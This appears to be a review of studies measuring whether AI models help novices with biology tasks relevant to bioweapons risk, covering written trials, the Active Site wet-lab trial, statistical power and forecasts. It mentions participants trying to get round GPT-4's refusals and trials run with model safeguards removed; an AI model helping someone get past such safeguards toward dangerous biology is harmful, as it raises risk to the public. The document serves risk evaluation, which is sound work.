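Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The comparison favors the novices more than it appears to, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the tests just mentioned. The result shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can answer some specialist questions better than a hurried specialist can, but not that the novice has become as capable as the specialist, who would presumably also do better with a model.

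On most of the sets, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices with models. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5% and the novices with models 42.2%. A person who copied the best model's answers would have scored higher than most of those who tried to improve on them, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects, on which the novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%.

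Anthropic found something similar in its virology task, whose participants had PhDs. It ran Mythos Preview alone as an agent five times, and all five protocols scored at or above the middle of the range for participants who had used the same model. Each protocol still contained three to five critical failures.

The score in a written trial therefore reflects a person's skill at using a model as well as the information the model can provide, so uplift can rise without a new model as people learn when to trust the answers. But an attacker would face the same difficulty as these novices, who had no answer key to check the model's answers against.

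### How far the designs can be compared

| Trial | People | Models and refusals | Who graded, and how | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of 3, plus 3 extra teams | Two models from 2023, with refusals | Eight specialists, who discussed each plan | Names of the models |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4, with refusals for students only | Blinded specialists with a rubric | Full tasks and rubric |
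| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Safeguards removed | Deloitte, with a rubric | Rubric |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 with the model, 6 without | Safeguards removed | A 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures | Rubric |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several models from 2025, with ordinary safeguards | Mostly fixed answers | Questions from the private tests |

The largest gains came from the newest models, but the studies also differed in other ways. RAND's teams used models that refused requests, while Anthropic's participants did not. Anthropic also asked for one long plan, while most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks were questions with a known answer, which suit a model much better. No study has given similar people the same task with a 2023 model and a 2026 model, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise from RAND's null result is due to better AI. Anthropic's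 virology series comes closest, but its working schedule also changed.

Sample sizes are also less comparable than they look. Of Zhang and colleagues' 57 novices, 47 had a technical background and worked on the longer computing tasks, usually one each. The other ten, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered all of the roughly 200 shorter questions, switching between having models and not having them from one task to the next. This design removes much of the noise from differences between people, since each person serves as their own comparison. But the results for six of the eight sets come from only ten people, and the researchers alternated the conditions in a fixed order instead of randomizing them. OpenAI's trial had fewer answers from each person but ten times as many people as this group of ten.

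Studies differ on how much refusals hindered participants. The students in OpenAI's study spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round GPT-4's safeguards, and RAND's teams sometimes gave up. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely hindered them. That figure comes from software that analysed participants' written comments, not from a count of refused requests. The same software recorded model refusals for 22% of the control group, who had no model, so it probably misread some comments. Many of the questions were also ordinary laboratory problems that were unlikely to prompt a refusal. The study is therefore better evidence that safeguards allow help with dual-use biology than that they fail to block openly dangerous requests.

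Grading is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Fixed answers leave little room for a grader's opinion, but they exist only for questions that someone has already solved. Plans have to be judged by experts, whose rubrics are mostly secret for the same reason as the most hazardous test questions. Developers also leave out information that this reason does not cover. Ho and Berg point out that a harmless fact such as the range of possible scores would have made Anthropic's cut-offs much easier to interpret. Individual scores with the biological content removed would also let outsiders calculate the uncertainty themselves, as RAND's published team scores do.

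## Trials in a real laboratory

In a wet-lab trial, researchers can measure what participants made, so graders don't have to judge whether a written plan would work. For example, researchers can check whether cells are alive, or sequence a piece of DNA to see whether it is correct. Two such trials, with 10 and 153 participants, have full public reports. Anthropic and AISI have each described their own laboratory work in a few sentences.

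### Small pilots and what they taught

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five to use the internet alone. Everyone attempted a common laboratory procedure, lasting three days, in which bacteria take up a piece of DNA and use it to make a harmless protein. Each day's work depended on the day before, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

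On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers defined success as detecting the protein in a person's samples, and they found it for only three people with o1 and two without.

Even the wider gap on the first attempt is weak evidence. If o1 made no difference, at least three of the four successes would fall in the o1 group by chance about a quarter of the time. With groups of five, the o1 group would need four more successes than the other group to reach statistical significance on the usual one-sided test.

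The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, for example by having an expert suggest how to word another prompt. The control group's three completions in five are therefore weak evidence of what people could do alone. The help may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, since it was probably more useful to people without a model.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, and that few or no people in the control group should be able to complete a good one. They also recommended dividing the work into separate segments, so that someone who fails early can still attempt the later parts. They advised against aiming for statistical significance, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, and thought researchers would learn more by closely watching how people use the model.

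Their own observations support the last point. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could watch and talk to them. They found it distracting, and it gave confident but wrong instructions about the equipment in front of them. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. A success rate would not have shown any of these problems. But a developer that must decide whether its model "significantly" helps novices needs some estimate of how much it helps, and variation between people is a reason to run larger trials rather than to stop estimating.

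Anthropic ran an earlier pilot in 2024, first described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, even without Claude, so there was little room for a model to help.

Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The pilot, in which eight people did basic work, supports only the narrower claim that some novices can learn simple techniques from the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that the pilot was not strong evidence either way. Through the Frontier Model Forum, the company then co-sponsored a larger study, which became the Active Site trial.

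AISI has published less about its laboratory studies than about its other tests. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It has not published the number of participants or any result for a control group. Without a control result, the first finding does not establish uplift, since the novices might have succeeded without the model, as novices did in Anthropic's pilot. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because the advice helped, but determined people may also have asked more questions, and people whose experiments were still going had more reason to keep asking.

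AISI reports that, in a related written task, non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in success rates depends on how well the control group did. If 10% of the control group had succeeded, the ratio would imply a 34% success rate with a model. If half had succeeded, it would imply 82%. Either would be a large gain, but nobody in that comparison had to carry out the protocol.

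### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of practical work, which Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and most (81%) were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other technical subjects, so they were close to the people that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe, though most had not finished a degree.

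The trial had five tasks. Participants began with pipetting, or measuring very small amounts of liquid accurately. In the cell culture task, they had to keep human cells alive and growing over several generations. In molecular cloning, they joined pieces of DNA into larger ones, and in virus production they got cells to make a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

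Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", because someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three skills. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three. For safety, Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and did not have participants carry a product from one task into the next.

Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could make as many attempts as they had time for.

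The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen conversations. The 76 people in the control group had only the internet, and the organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Everyone had the same four-hour training in using language models before learning which group they were in. Nobody could email or message other people for advice, or study the tasks at home. Four people in the control group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

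An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, at times registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who tested their samples did not. Each participant had an invented name, two couriers who had no part in the analysis collected the samples, and the scientists tested samples from both groups together.

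Active Site registered the trial before it began, and registered a detailed analysis plan later, before the researchers knew who was in which group. They made some changes along the way. The most important came after the trial ended, when they cut the amount of virus participants had to produce to succeed to a fifth of the original figure, because they had supplied too little starting material. They were still blinded, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour one group. As a result of the change, oddly, more people in the model group met the final criterion for success (14) than passed a separate test meant to mark partial success (10).

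### Nine people who finished

The next table gives the share of people who succeeded at each task. The shares include everyone the researchers assigned to a group, even those who dropped out. A 95% confidence interval follows each ratio.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio | P (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
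| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

Four of the 77 novices with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, so novices with models were about a fifth less likely to succeed in this trial. The direction of that result depended on one or two people, since one more success in the model group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18.

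If the models made no difference and the same nine people would have finished in either group, chance alone would put at least four of them in the model group about 76% of the time (*P* = 0.759). The result would have been statistically significant only if at least eight of the nine had been in the model group. Because the test was one-sided, it could not have detected whether the models made participants less likely to finish.

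The people who finished were probably unusually able. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, about 1.2% of the control group (55.3% × 18.4% × 11.8%), or about one person, would have completed all three with the internet alone, but five did. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. This doesn't explain all of it, so people who were good at one task must also have tended to be good at the others. Because so few people completed all three tasks, the main result depends heavily on which group those people happened to be in.

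### Why 153 people were too few

A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They needed about 75 people in each group to detect that difference, with about 14 people expected to complete the sequence in the control group and 31 in the model group.

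The simulations were about right for cell culture but greatly overestimated the control group's success rates on the other two core tasks. They predicted 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, but the actual rates were 18.4% and 11.8%. With so few successes, even a substantial benefit from the models would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

Doubling the odds of success is one way to define a substantial benefit. Five of the 76 people in the control group finished, so their odds were 5/71, or about 0.07. Doubling those odds would raise the success rate to a little over 12%, which would mean nine or ten successes in the model group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect such an effect, so it would have missed a real doubling nearly two times in three. The power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about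 17%, was 73%. A standard approximation gives similar figures, but the exact test used in the trial is stricter when successes are rare, so the true power was probably lower.

The low success rate limited the trial's statistical power more than the number of participants did. If half of the control group had finished, the same 153 people would have given the trial roughly 68% power to detect a doubling of the odds. The Los Alamos advice to choose a task that almost nobody can complete without a model carries this risk. It works well if the model enables many people to succeed, but if most people still fail with the model, researchers are left comparing two very small numbers of successes.

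### What "no significant difference" means

The result for the core sequence is compatible with the models making no difference, but it does not show that they made none. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so people with models might succeed anywhere from about a quarter as often as people without them to more than two and a half times as often.

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. As a claim about the relative increase, this is stronger than the main result supports, because the trial did not rule out a doubling, which most people would consider substantial.

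The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. That range excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. Under the conditions of the trial, the models probably did not enable more than about seven extra novices in every hundred to complete the core sequence.

The results show fairly clearly that mid-2025 models could not turn large numbers of students into competent virologists in eight weeks, but they do not establish whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

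The trial's conditions also differed from those an attacker would face. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the work, especially the cloning. Participants did not have to combine the skills into one continuous project. These choices made the work easier than a real attempt, but an attacker might have more than eight weeks and could use a model for planning and purchasing, which the trial left out. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

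### Signs of a smaller benefit

The best evidence that the models helped comes from cell culture. The model group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher, but the *P* value of 0.059 was slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (*P* = 0.025).

The evidence for these two results is similar, even though only the second is statistically significant, so the first should not be treated as a failure and the second as a discovery. The tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double the *P* values. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks besides pipetting and did not correct for the number of tests because they considered each task a distinct skill. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

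The model group also did better on other measures of cell culture. On average, they succeeded about six days earlier, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. These results come from the same people growing the same cells, so they are not independent confirmation. Even so, it seems more likely than not that the models gave novices some help with this task. The control group had a success rate of 55%, although many people had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher.

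The model group's lead in virus production may partly reflect its lead in cell culture. Participants had to succeed at cell culture first, so more people in the model group got the chance to try producing the virus. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 people with models (26%) produced the virus, compared with 9 of 42 without them (21%). The ratio of the two groups' success rates is about 1.23 in this subset, down from 1.54 among all participants. This comparison is not randomized, because it includes only people who succeeded at cell culture, but it is a reason not to count the cell culture and virus production results as separate successes for the models.

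Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. A larger share of the model group reached 21 of these steps, and the exception was the final step of cloning. (The plain-language summary by Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps.)

This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, like tosses of a fair coin, where 22 tosses would give at least 21 heads only about five times in a million. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started is likely to stay ahead for several steps. The tasks are not independent either, because the same people attempted all of them. Hong and colleagues allowed for the order of the steps by analysing how far each person got. They estimated the probability that models helped people progress at between 81%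 and 96%, depending on the task. Those figures suggest a benefit, but leave much more doubt than the coin-toss calculation would.

In cloning, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they requested the right materials at about the same rate. This fits the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the participants' conversations with the models.

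To estimate the overall effect more precisely, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It treats AI's effects on the tasks as related but not identical, so the estimate for a task with few successes moves towards the average for the others. It also allows for some participants being better than others at all the tasks.

For the core sequence, this gave a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the analysis's assumptions are right. The estimate is above 1, even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because the model group's better results on other tasks raise it. If the control group's success rate is 6.6%, a ratio of 1.32 would mean about two extra successes per hundred people.

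For a "typical" new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. The estimate applies to single tasks, not to completion of the core sequence, and it relies on five tasks to represent a whole field of laboratory work. More than three-quarters of the successes in the trial came from pipetting and cell culture, so the data contain much less information about the harder tasks. The estimate is a reasonable summary of the trial. It makes a very large average benefit unlikely, but no benefit, a modest benefit and a doubling all remain possible.

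Participants who scored higher on a test of visual puzzles did better at cell culture. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average scorer and someone in the top sixth, was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success. This was similar to the increase associated with access to models, about 1.8 times. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the models helped any particular kind of person more, but they could examine this only for cell culture because so few participants succeeded at most tasks.

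The researchers also found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture, whereas AISI did find a link in its own studies. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73. That estimate is too imprecise to contradict AISI's finding, but it doesn't support the idea that novices could have closed the gap simply by asking more questions.

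### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, while the trial was still running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, to collect forecasts of the results. The institute surveyed relevant experts and "superforecasters", people who have unusually good forecasting records. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

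The forecasters were fairly close for the group that had only the internet. They predicted that 12%, or about nine of the 76 people, would succeed, and five did, which is within the range that chance could produce. For the group that had models, they predicted about 21 successes out of 77, but there were only four. The 95% interval for that group's success rate is about 2% to 13%, well below the forecast. The forecasters also expected the models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which is outside the range that the trial's data support. Their main mistake was therefore overestimating how much the models would help, rather than underestimating how hard the tasks were.

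The trial's planners had overestimated the effect by even more. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies, so the error may partly reflect a general habit rather than a misjudgement specific to AI. The forecasts matter beyond this trial because people who set policy on biological risk often have to rely on expert expectations when they have no laboratory data.

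Active Site also wanted to know how the results would change the forecasters' views of biological risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of their risk forecasts narrowed noticeably after they saw the results and one another's answers. Because they saw both, it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from the results and how much from moving towards the group.

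The trial's results and the forecasts both apply to the AI of mid-2025. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the study as models and users improve. As of early December 2026, no randomized wet-lab trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The trials described here all studied novices, so there is also no comparable measurement of how much a model helps a trained biologist in the lab.

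## Why high test scores did not become success in the laboratory

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored almost all the specialists who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. That summer, novices in Active Site's laboratory who could use o3 and rival models completed the core tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled a low success rate. But the models almost certainly did not provide the 15-point gain forecasters had expected.

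The test compares a model with a specialist on a question that someone else has written, while the trial compares a person who has a model with one who has only the rest of the internet. A high score gives a novice an advantage in the laboratory only if the novice asks about the right problem, the model answers correctly, the novice can carry out the answer despite having little practice, and the answer is better than what a search or a video would have provided.

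### Practical know-how

Many people would attribute the result to tacit knowledge, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the historical case for this explanation in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A written protocol contains only what its writers could put into words, and people at another site have to adapt it to their own equipment and conditions. One Soviet facility received extensive protocols and samples for a weapon that another institute had designed, but still needed five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work beside them.

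On this view, a model's instructions are like any other written information. A novice cannot tell whether they are right, and even perfect instructions do not give anyone the skill to follow them. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by apprenticeship. Olvera argues that tests of textbook knowledge will measure the danger inaccurately if physical work is the constraint.

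The Soviet example is about an organisation producing a weapon, while Active Site's student volunteers were attempting a few standard laboratory techniques. The example is therefore better evidence about the later stages of a weapons programme, which no published uplift trial has covered, than about why the volunteers failed at cloning.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole protocol in order or recognise a common failure in weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that the expert judgement needed to diagnose such failures is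 a real barrier for novices. But they warn that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is unlikely to stop someone who has time to practise.

Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are within reach, citing the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, each year. Most of those people had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence of what someone could learn alone. Brent and McKelvey also dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. Olvera cites Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose microbiologists and other specialists attempted a biological attack that harmed nobody. These two cases, a success in chemistry and a failure in biology,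 do not establish how often such attempts succeed or fail in either field.

The Active Site trial is more informative because it recorded everyone who tried. So few people passed the pipetting test at first that, on the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the requirement for moving on to other tasks. By the end, about four in five had met the full standard, and more than half of the control group had succeeded at cell culture. These results fit SecureBio's estimates for basic skills. The much lower success rates in cloning and virus production are harder to interpret, because the trial lasted eight weeks, near the short end of "weeks to months", and some who failed might have succeeded with more time.

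The best sign that the models helped came in cell culture, which depends heavily on handling cells and judging them by eye. There was no sign that the models improved final success at cloning, which begins with a problem on a computer. This is some evidence against physical skill being the main obstacle, because if it were, the models should have helped least with the most hands-on work. The differences are small enough that chance could have produced this pattern, but it is a reason to look at what the models told people.

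Virologists' forecasts give some support to the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. The 17 virologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median forecast that 30% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters predicted 8%, and the actual figure was 6.6%. The virologists' overestimate may be noise, since there were so few of them, but it is also what we would expect if experienced people no longer notice how much they know.

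### Wrong advice

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on an early step in the cloning task that required no manual skill, in which participants used a computer to work out which of the supplied options would produce the right result.

Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to make the correct products. Most people therefore appeared to have known what to do but failed at the laboratory work.

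The count of 56 was too high because it included people who had requested several options that happened to include the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a combination that could not work, and four others had used a workable combination with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

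These figures allow a rough division of the 65 people with models who did not complete the task:

| What happened | People | Share of the 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 26% |
| Made a choice that could not work | 31 | 48% |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 17 | 26% |

Laboratory work was the only remaining obstacle for about a quarter of them, though people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as" 41%, because people who made good choices were probably more able in general. If all 60 had made workable choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12, but this estimate is optimistic.

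The reanalysis offers a stronger explanation for why so few people with models succeeded than for why they did no better than the control group, in which 14 of 76 people completed the same task. The recount covers only the people with models, so it cannot show whether the control group made bad choices less often. It also covers only one step of one of the three core tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect advice and that the quality of a participant's prompt mattered a lot. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope much better with poor prompts, so a new trial could find more uplift. This is good evidence that one cause of failure has shrunk, but nobody has yet tested how many more novices would succeed as a result. The forecasters, who knew the 2025 results but made their predictions before this reanalysis appeared,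 expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030.

### Help that novices did not draw out

A more skilled user might have got better advice from the same model. In a personal account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's leaders explains that such a trial measures the combination of a model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. Many people may be slow to learn to use AI well, and other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

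The participants' records partly support this. Although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words). Novices with models also usually scored below the models working alone in Zhang and colleagues' written trial.

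Yet neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success in cell culture. Each standard-deviation increase in images uploaded was associated with 0.95 times the odds of success (interval 0.59 to 1.52). These comparisons cannot settle whether either one helped, because someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which would hide a benefit from asking. The number of prompts also does not measure their quality.

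Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difference probably did not come from one group having a harder time. The loss of confidence could reflect wrong advice, poor prompting or both.

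Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which text conveys poorly. This supports the idea that laboratory work involves know-how that is hard to write down, but it also suggests that people can learn some of it without a mentor. Because the control group had YouTube too, the comparison measured what the models added beyond a good, free source of instruction.

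### What the benchmarks leave out

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning problems, yet the models still gave wrong advice about cloning. One likely reason is that specialists write the test questions, using the correct technical terms and including the facts that matter. A novice may not know which facts matter, and cannot easily tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that test scores can therefore overstate a model's value to an untrained person.

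Ho and Berg had raised a broader version of this problem in June 2025, two weeks before the trial began. They reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological-risk evaluations. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored very highly on most of the public benchmarks. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they did such evaluations.

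They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find online. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA because a real attacker could look up the correct version of each protocol.

Ho and Berg also noted that developers' evaluations barely tested two obstacles, physical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They did not fully accept the sceptics' case about either, writing that expert discussions of the risk do not treat physical skill as clearly more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because nobody could rule the danger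 out.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, had made similar complaints about the evidence six months earlier but reached a more reassuring conclusion. They stressed that information alone is not enough, because a person must also intend to cause harm and then make, test and release an agent. They also found the early studies weak. Anthropic, for example, had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without full details of its methods, and a single contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four studies they reviewed. They concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk, and that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed.

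The paper's criticism of the studies is more convincing than that conclusion, since the RAND and OpenAI trials were too small to rule out a real benefit. The paper also came out before models outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Its argument about the chain has held up better, because Active Site supplied a laboratory and all the materials, so even a large gain in that trial would have shown help with only part of what an attacker needs.

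The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough idea of how much experts and superforecasters think laboratory performance matters. Before the trial's results came out, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, was 0.3%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with models and 5% of the control group completed the core tasks, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. The actual results lowered the estimate slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

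SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* responds to the complaint that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. It agrees that wet-lab uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that evaluations still have a place in a hierarchy that starts with theoretical arguments. The practical argument for benchmarks is that they are faster. According to METR's account, companies have days or at most a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The same account proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. Only one trial so far has been large enough for this, and one comparison cannot show how the relationship between test scores and laboratory success will change as scores rise.

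### Whether novices are the right people to test

People with some training know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already have some of the manual skills, so they may well be the first to benefit if a model becomes dangerous. If so, a threshold defined by what novices can do would be crossed only after trained people could already benefit, and the Active Site result provides little evidence about the people who matter most.

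Written trials give this some support. In Anthropic's trial, PhD-level biologists scored nearly twice as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it, although their protocols still contained serious errors. Hong and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise may explain why AI has sped up trained researchers' work in other projects but did little for the novices in their own study.

The main reply is that there are far more novices. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access needed to make use of dangerous biological information. The number of extra successful attacks that a model causes in a group is roughly

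*N* × *i* × Δ*p*,

where *N* is the size of the group, *i* is the share who would attempt an attack and Δ*p* is how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 30,000 experts and 30 million people with a general science background, and that one in a million of each would try. If the model adds 10 percentage points for experts and 0.1 points for the others, the expected numbers of extra successes are 0.003 and 0.03. The larger group adds ten times as much risk even though each member gains a hundredth as much.

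This does not answer the point about timing, because a model might at first help experts but not novices. All of the added risk would then come from the small group of experts. Experts also differ in skill. Aum Shinrikyo's specialists had relevant degrees but, Olvera argues, lacked experience with the specific steps their attack required.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each group and level of expertise. According to the paper, lone attackers would mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups could combine that help with shared skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with so much, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more in absolute terms. A trial with novices cannot measure the effects on organised groups or states.

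Trials with experts are rarer partly because they are harder to run. METR notes that teams of experts are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that dual-use research requires more careful oversight. Experts also differ greatly from one another, so differences between participants in a small trial could easily look like an effect of the model.

### What can distort an uplift trial

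*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was under way, and two people worked on both the paper and the trial. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology, and expected that three would never be published because of security or commercial concerns. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own trials.

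Paskov and colleagues group the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it is meant to measure. Internal validity is whether the model caused the difference between the groups, and external validity is whether the result applies to other people and settings. Several of the problems the interviewees described can be checked against the design of the Active Site trial.

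| Problem | How it can mislead | In the Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | No gain on one route does not rule out gains on others | Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory |
| Unrepresentative volunteers | Attackers may have different skills and motives | Mostly undergraduates, with hourly pay and a completion bonus |
| Uneven skill with AI | The result may reflect the users more than the model | Four hours of training for everyone |
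| Changing models | The treatment at the end differs from the one at the start | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived during the last three weeks |
| Contamination | AI use by the control group hides a benefit | Separate workspaces, with chatbots blocked; four people admitted using AI |
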